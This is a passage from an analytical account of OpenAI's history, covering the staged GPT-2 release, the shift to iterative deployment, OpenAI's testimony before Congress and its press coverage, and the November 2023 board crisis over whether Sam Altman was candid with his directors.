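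In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full model. They had no previous experience in language modeling. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected their own training data by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had done. Their model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the text they tested. Four years later people were still downloading the dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

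The students argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that they had shown it was not. This is a good objection to any hope of keeping the model from a determined group, but a weaker one to OpenAI's stated view that others could reproduce the model and that withholding it would gain time. Withholding it gained about six months, partly because other developers cooperated. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had published a full-size version by then.

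It is harder to say whether the time was useful. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for recognizing their own output. OpenAI's experiments partly support him, since its detectors became more accurate when it trained them on text from larger models. The samples it published in May helped outside researchers, but they could not adapt the full model or generate new kinds of text with it.

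Howard had also pointed out that a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily spend $100,000 on its own model, while a small organization trying to resist the campaign could not. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore do least to stop the most capable attackers. But he also saw value in a delay, and he ended undecided. Computer security researchers who find a flaw normally warn the people affected before publishing the details, and he did not want AI developers to abandon that custom before they had adopted it.

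By November, OpenAI had little reason to keep waiting, because other developers had released larger language models since August. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

### A publicity stunt or a rehearsal?

Howard found that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. They complained that GPT-2 was a larger version of a known design and that OpenAI had no reason to hide it except to make it seem special. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies.

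Howard thought the first complaint missed the point because the public cared about what the model could do. Disinformation would harm its victims whether or not the underlying mathematics was new. The charge of publicity-seeking is more serious. OpenAI gained attention, and it advertised for staff at the end of its announcement. Less than a month later, it introduced the capped-profit company through which it meant to raise billions of dollars. A reputation for building models too powerful to release would have been useful to it. The timing does not prove that OpenAI held the model back for publicity, and it could have believed the caution was warranted while also welcoming the coverage.

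Some defenders thought OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2 even though it might be fairly harmless. In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), in the online magazine The Gradient, Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued that the field should practice on cases with limited consequences before it faced a dangerous one. He expected someone to copy the model within months, but still thought the decision was worthwhile because it forced researchers to discuss a question most of them had treated as settled.

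Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, made much the same case in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). If researchers ever built AGI, he said, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and where none existed, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". But if people come to remember the decision to hold back GPT-2 as a false alarm, they may pay less attention to the next warning.

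Other researchers took positions in between. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual approach but doubted that it needed "all the fanfare".

OpenAI's precedent had some influence on how others published, as Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wrote about eight months after the announcement. The Grover researchers held back their largest model at first. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, limited its release of a chatbot and described how people could misuse it. The Israeli startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and pointed out that this matched what OpenAI and the Grover team had made public.

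A short delay was reasonable given what anyone knew in February 2019. Nobody had studied how readers would respond to text of this quality, and OpenAI could release the model later but could not take it back once it had. OpenAI had much less reason to exclude nearly all independent researchers while briefing reporters. Excluding them lost OpenAI the trust of some of the people best placed to judge its claims and did nothing to reduce misuse.

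### What the caution cost OpenAI

Holding back GPT-2 would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's sincerity if it had required a sacrifice that an insincere company would be reluctant to make, but OpenAI gave up fairly little. It lost no sales because GPT-2 was not a product, and it kept the scientific credit because it had published the paper. Much of the loss fell on other people. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher whom Zelikman quoted, thought OpenAI had acted responsibly but regretted the loss to tinkerers who might have built applications or startups on the model.

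Withholding GPT-2 brought OpenAI months of criticism and ridicule from the field it recruited from, and its staff spent much of 2019 on detection, partnerships and policy. It could have stopped this work after February if it had wanted only headlines. If its only aim had been to protect a technical lead, it probably would not have published samples from the withheld versions or, in the end, the full weights, although competitors had caught up by the time of that release. OpenAI also kept to its staged schedule after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July.

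OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is decent evidence that the people who managed the release took misuse seriously. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if caution meant giving up revenue or letting a rival get ahead, because in 2019 it faced neither choice. People who admired the decision had good reason to think OpenAI was more thoughtful about publication than most laboratories, but there was not yet evidence that it would hold back a profitable model.

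### From staged release to iterative deployment

In June 2020, OpenAI began to let selected developers use its next model, GPT-3, over the internet while the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, instead of publishing the weights in stages as it had with GPT-2. OpenAI could begin with a few users, watch what they did, limit how much text they generated and cut off anyone who broke the rules. It could also withdraw access later, which is not possible with published weights. Because OpenAI could sell this access, the safer way to share a model was now also the more profitable one.

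OpenAI came to call the general approach iterative deployment, which meant releasing systems to the public early and correcting them from experience. It kept its language models closed for years. In April 2025, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap described a planned open model as "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The best argument for the approach is what OpenAI learned about misuse. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it reported stopping hundreds of people and groups that had tried to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared most for political disinformation, but many of them were doing other things, such as advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's texts because it feared long fake articles, but a trial showed that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the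 rules. It came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater risk. The 2019 studies had concentrated on articles, and it is hard to see how OpenAI would have discovered its mistake without real users.

The same experience shows that, with this method, some users do harm before the company learns to stop them. That is tolerable if the harm is spam, but it would be much less so if one misuse or one system failure could kill many people.

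### How OpenAI retold the story

In March 2025 OpenAI gave a new explanation for withholding GPT-2. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, which it could prepare for only by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gives GPT-2 as the example. OpenAI now expected gradual progress and believed that the way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from it.

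Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the post but accused his former employer of rewriting history. He wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of the caution had depended on AGI arriving suddenly. Nolan (2025) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment.

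The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In its February announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by citing fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. In its May update, it explained staged release as a way to give people time to study each model, which is close to how it describes iterative deployment today. OpenAI's version has some support too. Clark described GPT-2 as practice for AGI, though one can want practice without expecting a leap. The staged plan was also not public in February, when OpenAI said only that it was not releasing the trained model.

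OpenAI also seems to have edited the post. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version in which OpenAI had treated systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" and "didn't release the model". The current version more accurately reads "initially didn't release". It is unclear whether OpenAI made the change in response to Brundage.

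Brundage cared about the history because of what it implied for future decisions. He thought the post treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and that OpenAI's systems might differ too much from one release to the next. OpenAI did say in the post that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might restrict the model to trusted users or test it only in secure settings.

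In April 2026 Altman gave a third version, recalling that OpenAI had been nervous about publishing GPT-2's weights because it was unsure of the effects on society. "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry," he wrote, but he added that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. This is closer to Brundage's account than the 2025 post was, since Altman now described GPT-2 as the origin of the current policy instead of its opposite.

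The word "misplaced" is fair if it means only that the harm never came, not that OpenAI should have known this in February 2019, when its stated reason for waiting was uncertainty. Mowshowitz made this point about the 2025 post, writing that the concerns "look silly now, but that's hindsight". Elsewhere in the same statement, Altman still promised to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and to relax limits as evidence came in, which is roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

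## How far did press and officials trust OpenAI before November 2023?

OpenAI's staff were advising Congress on AI well before the company had a product to sell, taking part in House hearings in 2018 and 2019. Altman testified in the Senate in May 2023, six months before the board dismissed him. At each hearing, legislators could treat OpenAI's witness as a neutral expert or as an interested party. Over the same years, journalists and critics warned that OpenAI was moving away from its founding ideals. Their warnings had little visible effect on officials, for more than one possible reason.

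### The nonprofit witness of 2018

In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, dated April 18, 2018, and prepared for a House subcommittee on information technology, Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, introduced OpenAI as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company". He attached the full text of its new Charter and offered it as a model, writing that it should become easier for private companies to commit publicly to high standards. He thought that if developers agreed on ethical norms early, the norms could later become templates for law, and government might avoid "reactive regulation".

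Clark did not explain who could hold OpenAI to the Charter. But he sensibly wrote to the subcommittee that, however well-meaning he and the other panelists were, the surest way for officials to get a correct view of AI was "learning about it yourself". He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, might measure progress in AI. He also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until 1995.

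Two months later, Greg Brockman testified before two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which published the transcript in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Both he and Barbara Comstock, who chaired the hearing, introduced OpenAI as a nonprofit. Brockman had the Charter in front of him and described its sections on leaving time for safety, spreading the benefits widely, and working with others. He left out the fourth section, on staying at the cutting edge of AI, perhaps because he thought it had less to do with his subject, responsibility.

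Members mostly asked Brockman to explain the technology and predict its effects. Daniel Lipinski came closest to challenging him, pointing out that Brockman expected AGI sooner than the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates and advises for Congress. The GAO's chief scientist, Tim Persons, had testified that general AI was unlikely for decades, if it came at all. Brockman replied that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years, so nobody could confidently rule out AGI in the near term. His refusal to rule it out has held up better than the GAO's forecast, so members had good reason to ask him where AI was going.

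The members had less reason to ignore how OpenAI paid for its work. When Elizabeth Esty asked about ethics, Brockman said OpenAI thought the technology and its proceeds belonged to everyone. No one at the hearing asked who funded the company or whether it could remain a nonprofit. The founders had doubted since 2017 that donations would be enough, and OpenAI formed its for-profit partnership less than three months after Brockman testified. His description of OpenAI was accurate when he gave it, but a question about funding might have alerted Congress to the change months before OpenAI announced it.

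### Two hearings in June 2019

By June 2019 OpenAI had announced the capped-profit company, and Clark, now its policy director, had stopped calling it a nonprofit. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), he called it "an artificial intelligence research company". Dropping "nonprofit" was defensible after the change, but the testimony did not mention the new business or its investors. OpenAI was then negotiating Microsoft's approval rights, though it is unclear how much Clark knew about those talks.

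Jack Clark of OpenAI testified to the House intelligence committee about deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, had just warned that a troll farm could use text-generating algorithms to flood social media with false stories when he introduced OpenAI as "a research and technology company". OpenAI had built such a generator, GPT-2, and had published a larger version of it the month before. In his written testimony, Clark described it as an example of caution under uncertainty. According to the transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, 2019), no member asked him about GPT-2 or about OpenAI's funding or interests.

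One member, Chris Stewart, came close to the question OpenAI had spent four months on when he asked the panel whether the algorithms behind deepfakes should be open-source. David Doermann, who had run the Pentagon's research program on manipulated media, said they should, and Stewart moved on without hearing from Clark.

Members were much more suspicious of social media companies. Schiff asked whether it was time to end the platforms' immunity from lawsuits over users' posts, and the senior Republican, Devin Nunes, called the platforms "tech oligarch companies". Members treated Facebook as a business whose interests might conflict with the public's, and they asked Clark for advice about it. This was partly because the fake videos that worried the committee were spreading on the platforms, while nobody had traced any comparable harm to GPT-2.

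Clark returned to the House on June 26, this time before the full science committee. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that he called OpenAI "a technical research lab". The chairwoman, Eddie Bernice Johnson, introduced him by listing his other roles at Georgetown University, a Washington think tank and a Stanford project that tracks AI progress. These descriptions were true, and they made him sound more like an academic than a company's representative.

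Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, testified beside him. She told the committee that much of what people knew about AI came from companies' marketing departments. Companies were adopting ethical principles, she said, but she knew of no case in which such promises were "backed by public enforcement". She did not name OpenAI, but her point applied to its Charter.

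Later Roger Marshall asked how to encourage developers to make their products safe when users might not notice the benefit. Clark, who worked for a developer, suggested benchmarks and competitions because technologists "love competing with each other". Whittaker, an outside critic, wanted companies to be liable for the harm they caused. Their roles might explain the difference, which Marshall did not pursue.

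| Hearing | Witness | How the witness described OpenAI | Main requests to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 18, 2018 | Clark | Nonprofit research company | Help develop ethical norms; fund AI students and retraining; measure progress |
| June 26, 2018 | Brockman | Nonprofit | Measure progress through existing agencies |
| June 13, 2019 | Clark | AI research company | Measure fake media; fund detection and public education |
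| June 26, 2019 | Clark | Technical research lab | Test AI systems for bias; fund research across disciplines |

None of these requests would have limited what OpenAI could build or release. They could still have been sincere, because a government that cannot measure a technology will probably regulate it badly. Clark also wrote in June 2019 that he suspected large-scale regulation would be needed as fake media improved.

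### Why Congress asked so little

Congress had few people who could have questioned OpenAI closely. At the 2018 hearing, Bill Foster, a physicist, asked whether anyone on the panel thought Congress had enough technical capacity to deal with AI. He called the shortage a huge problem and said cuts to congressional staff had made it worse.

Even the government's independent advice drew partly on OpenAI. Clark had contributed to a GAO-led report on AI, as he mentioned in his April 2018 testimony. At the June hearing, Persons said he had learned from OpenAI that AI systems often produce surprising results. It is sensible for the GAO to consult people who build the technology, and Persons plainly did not adopt OpenAI's view of AGI, but the two witnesses Lipinski compared were not entirely separate sources.

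Members were just as friendly to others. The third witness in 2018, Fei-Fei Li, represented an education nonprofit but was also a chief scientist at Google Cloud, as Comstock told the room. Nobody asked Li about Google's interests either, so OpenAI's nonprofit status cannot explain much of the friendliness.

### A profile and an internal email

In February 2020 MIT Technology Review published Karen Hao's profile *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*. Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends of the company and other experts. She concluded that competition and the need for money had eroded OpenAI's founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. She also described unusual secrecy, including a large research project that OpenAI had not disclosed.

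Hao's profile was the most thorough outside account of OpenAI at the time. Her interviews were better evidence of how the company worked than its public statements were, but they were weaker evidence about safety. A secretive laboratory may still test its models carefully, and OpenAI had said in its Charter that it expected to become less open. Hao's main charge was that OpenAI did not behave as it claimed to, which should have made readers more cautious about its other promises.

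Altman accepted part of this in an email to staff, which Hao published in 2025 in her book *Empire of AI* and in an excerpt in MIT Technology Review. He called it a fair criticism that people's perception of OpenAI differed from the reality. In Hao's account, he proposed to address this by changing the public messaging, not how the company worked. He also defended the changes she had criticized, writing that it was good that OpenAI had learned to adapt in pursuit of its mission. He thought the leak of internal documents was the most serious problem.

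Hao summarized the email as showing that Altman preferred to change OpenAI's messaging rather than its conduct. A chief executive who thought the company had changed for good reasons would also want to explain the changes better. Either way, Altman knew in early 2020 that outsiders had an outdated and flattering picture of OpenAI.

AI researchers, technology reporters and OpenAI's staff read the profile, as did Musk. He wrote on Twitter that OpenAI should be more open and that his confidence in Dario Amodei, who led much of its research, was "not high" on safety. Within a year Amodei had left to co-found Anthropic, which came to have a stronger reputation for safety than OpenAI.

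There is little sign that the profile affected officials. It appeared a few weeks before the pandemic came to dominate American politics, and it did not allege that OpenAI had broken any law. Congress had no decision to make about OpenAI in 2020, so even a legislator who believed the whole profile would have had no obvious way to act on it. The email could not have influenced anyone outside the company until it became public five years later.

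### The GPT-3 license and the founding of Anthropic

In September 2020 Microsoft announced that it had an exclusive license to GPT-3. Other customers kept their online access, but only Microsoft could use the underlying technology in its own products. Musk complained that this seemed "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

The license to Microsoft was a public warning that OpenAI's commercial ties were deepening, and developers and the technology press discussed it widely. Officials could easily see it as ordinary business. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would license some of its technology to Microsoft, and it broke no promise by granting the license. The license also did not show that either company was careless about safety.

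The departures that followed were harder to interpret. In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. It said it supported the move and that their new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. In May 2021, the group introduced Anthropic, an AI company that aimed to build safer and more understandable systems, with $124 million from investors. Clark, who had given Congress OpenAI's Charter, had also left the company and was one of Anthropic's founders.

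Press accounts usually explained the split as a dispute over commercialization and safety. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei, who had worked on GPT-3 himself, denied that the group had left because of the Microsoft deal or because it opposed commercial products. He said the disagreement was about how to handle such deals and products, and he thought people with a different vision should pursue it instead of arguing with someone else's.

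The senior researchers who founded Anthropic gave up positions at OpenAI, a leading laboratory, so their departure was stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint. It was not conclusive, since founding a rival could also make them rich. Outsiders had little information, because both sides were polite in public and nobody told a congressional committee that OpenAI had become unsafe. Officials took a close interest in AI companies only after Anthropic had become one. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company at the White House. An official could see Anthropic as a sign that the industry was growing and never ask why its founders had left OpenAI.

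### Altman in the Senate

ChatGPT made OpenAI famous in late 2022, and Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He had dined with about 60 House members the evening before, according to CNBC. At the hearing, he said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He proposed safety standards, independent audits, and a new federal agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licenses. Brockman had told the House in 2018 that no new agency was necessary. The change of position was reasonable because AI had advanced a great deal in those five years.

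Many senators were impressed. Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the committee to "plead with us to regulate them". The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told reporters afterward that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", CNN reported.

John Kennedy of Louisiana went further and asked Altman, after hearing his proposals, whether he would be qualified to administer such rules himself. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send names of other candidates. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI", and Kennedy replied that Altman needed a lawyer or an agent.

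Kennedy has a dry sense of humor and may not have meant the job offer seriously. But senators do not usually ask the head of a company whether he would like to regulate his industry, even as a joke. Altman's answer about equity also made him seem disinterested, but it was incomplete. According to OpenAI's website that summer, he held no equity directly but had a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund. He had also invested in companies that might do business with OpenAI. Wired reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had signed a letter of intent in 2019 to buy $51 million of chips from Rain, a startup Altman had backed. People can also want power, influence or a place in history without owning shares.

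At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, testified alongside Altman. He quoted OpenAI's 2015 promise to work free of financial pressure and said that, seven years later, the company was largely beholden to Microsoft. Unlike Hao's profile, this criticism reached the senators in person, so ignorance cannot explain why it had little effect. Altman agreed with Marcus that AI needed strict oversight, so the senators probably saw no reason to choose between them.

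### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities before release, partly through outside experts. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, share information about risks, publicly report their systems' limits, and develop ways for people to recognize AI-generated content.

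The wording gave the companies considerable discretion. Most of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they did not apply to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. The companies did not specify how much testing was enough, or what result would stop a release. The agreement set no penalty for breaking it. A company that publicly broke a promise to the president might still suffer for it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public.

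The commitments are weak evidence that the government trusted OpenAI in particular. The White House accepted the same promises from Meta, which few officials considered especially cautious. But the administration did rely on all seven companies to report on themselves, and it had no independent body that could check their models. OpenAI separately went further that month, promising a share of its computing power to research on controlling very capable AI.

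### What the press made of OpenAI

Coverage in 2023 was divided. The New York Times noted that Altman's hearing was friendly, while recent hearings with other technology executives had been antagonistic. Reports of the hearing usually led with his call for regulation, which was accurate but was also the message OpenAI wanted people to hear. An executive warning about his own product is newsworthy, so reporters could give Altman's warnings a lot of space without trusting him.

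Other journalists were openly hostile. In February 2023 Vice published an essay by Chloe Xiang arguing that OpenAI had become corporate, closed-source and for-profit, everything it had promised not to be. A month earlier, Billy Perrigo had reported in TIME that a contractor for OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label disturbing text so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid it. Readers who followed technology closely could find plenty of reasons to doubt OpenAI, but someone who saw only the evening news in May would more likely have seen a worried executive asking for rules.

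### The lobbying in Brussels

Perrigo published another investigation in TIME on June 20, 2023, five weeks after the Senate hearing. Using documents obtained from the European Commission, he reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. The act would place heavy requirements, such as human oversight and documentation, on AI systems classed as high-risk. Some lawmakers wanted to put general-purpose systems in that class. In a paper it sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses.

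The version of the act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify all general-purpose systems as high-risk, but it did impose separate duties on the makers of large models. Other companies had also argued against the broader rule, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper mattered. OpenAI told TIME that it had commented at policymakers' request and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

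Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thought the episode exposed a contradiction. OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, he said, but resisted when someone tried to make those measures a legal minimum. Still, a person could honestly hold both of the views OpenAI expressed. Altman asked the Senate to license systems above a high threshold of capability, and OpenAI told Brussels that one particular model, already two years old, fell below the level that needed strict rules. Both views also suited OpenAI, since they left its existing products largely alone.

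In London in May 2023, Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not, which did not help the defense. Two days later, he said the company had no plans to leave.

European officials already knew about the lobbying that TIME reported, because OpenAI had sent them the paper. They knew OpenAI was one of many companies with a commercial interest in the act, and Parliament regulated large models anyway. The White House announced its voluntary commitments a month after the report. Lobbying is legal and almost all large companies do it, so the report gave American officials no reason to exclude OpenAI, though it did give them a reason to ask which specific rules the company would accept. The voluntary commitments did not test that.

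### Did officials defer to OpenAI?

Officials may simply have wanted expertise. On this view, legislators questioned OpenAI gently at the 2018 and 2019 hearings because they were trying to learn about a new technology. They were not deciding whether to fund OpenAI or approve a product. They also heard from critics, since Whittaker testified alongside Clark, and Marcus alongside Altman.

There is good evidence that officials did not simply trust OpenAI, even in 2023. At the Senate hearing, Marsha Blackburn pressed Altman to promise that OpenAI would not train its models on musicians' work without consent, and Josh Hawley argued for letting people sue AI companies. Italy's data protection authority had already forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month over privacy. In July, The Washington Post reported that the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had harmed consumers through false statements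 or poor data security. On October 30, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests.

This explanation fits 2018 and 2019 well. Members asked OpenAI's witnesses about the subjects they knew best, and they were just as gentle with a scientist from Google. It fits the Senate hearing less well, because Blumenthal and Kennedy praised or flattered Altman in ways they did not generally praise or flatter technology executives. They seem to have given him credit for being candid about the dangers of AI. Such candor carried little risk for OpenAI in May 2023, when Congress was nowhere near passing a law, and it was little evidence of what the company would do when safety and revenue conflicted.

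Officials were also selective in their skepticism. They investigated privacy, copyright and false statements, where people had already complained and agencies had laws to enforce. No agency was responsible for examining whether OpenAI's nonprofit board could restrain the business, and officials had no comparable way to do so. Altman told the Senate that a nonprofit governed the company, which was legally correct, but officials had only OpenAI's word for how well this worked in practice.

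## What did the November 2023 board crisis show about nonprofit control?

Six months after Altman told the Senate that a nonprofit governed OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors used their strongest power by firing him. Within five days they agreed to take him back. They had a clear legal right to fire him, but most of OpenAI's staff and its largest investor wanted him to return, and the directors could not run the company without them.

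### Five days in November

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked for OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director.

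In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid" with the directors, which made it harder for them to do their job. The board gave no examples. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

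OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from Musk's lawsuit, records Sutskever's account of the exchange, given under oath in October 2025. He also recalled a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, though he did not know which side had suggested it. He opposed the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but the talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

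Meanwhile, Murati moved to rehire Altman (Fortune, 2023). On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI team. Microsoft also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff.

On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. Sutskever signed it too. He said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*.

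The board gave way on November 21. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman of a new board with Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. When OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on November 29, it added a non-voting observer from Microsoft and promised an independent review. Altman told the staff that the company had lost no employees or customers.

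### The reasons directors gave later

For six months, outsiders had little explanation of Altman's firing beyond the phrase "not consistently candid". Toner gave her first long account in May 2024 on a podcast, The TED AI Show. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she disputed speculation that a technical advance had frightened the directors. She said the problem was that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright.

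The online post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* transcribes her examples. She said the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, and that he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes several times. According to Toner, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

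The ChatGPT example is not the strongest, though it received the most attention. Taylor and Summers answered that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Boards do not usually approve every product, and few people expected this one to become famous. Toner's account of how she learned of the release also changed slightly, although Altman was not the source in either version. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she said in her testimony for the 2026 trial that she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew.

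Sutskever gave more detailed evidence in a 52-page memo, mostly screenshots, that he wrote at the outside directors' request. He began it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to the outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until departures from the board left a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

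In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer exposed a serious weakness in the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. One section concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced in November 2023, and the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about what Jason Kwon, one of OpenAI's senior lawyers, thought about that review. Sutskever had never asked Kwon, and he testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

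Murati had firsthand knowledge. In video testimony played at the trial, she said Altman had told her, incorrectly, that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, as Futurism reported. This appears to be the same episode. She also said he would tell one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her sworn account is better evidence than Sutskever's memo, but the two are not independent, because Sutskever had relied on her.

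The witnesses had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he also stood to lose money if his testimony damaged the company.

The table separates the main allegations by subject.

| Allegation | Who made it | Subject | Reply or weakness |
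|---|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Toner, McCauley | Honesty and oversight | OpenAI's new directors called it a research project using an existing model |
| He did not disclose that he owned the Startup Fund | Toner | Honesty | OpenAI said in 2024 that the arrangement was temporary and had been the quickest way to set up the fund |
| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner | Honesty and safety | She did not give details in the interview |
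| He said lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review | Murati; Sutskever secondhand | Honesty and safety | Sutskever did not check with the lawyer |
| He lied to directors to remove Toner | Toner | Honesty | Altman denied trying to deceive the board |
| He set executives against one another | Sutskever, Murati | Honesty and management | Much of the memo was secondhand |

These allegations relate to safety only indirectly, since none of them is that Altman released a model he knew to be dangerous. OpenAI had told the public that its board could put the mission ahead of profit, and the directors could not do this well if the chief executive misinformed them about how the company tested its models. Sutskever testified at the trial that Altman's behavior did not help OpenAI reach any large goal, including building AGI safely.

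Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, described a more direct safety lapse. She testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*. Because Microsoft deployed the model, the incident is weaker evidence about Altman than about whether OpenAI could enforce its own review.

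### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

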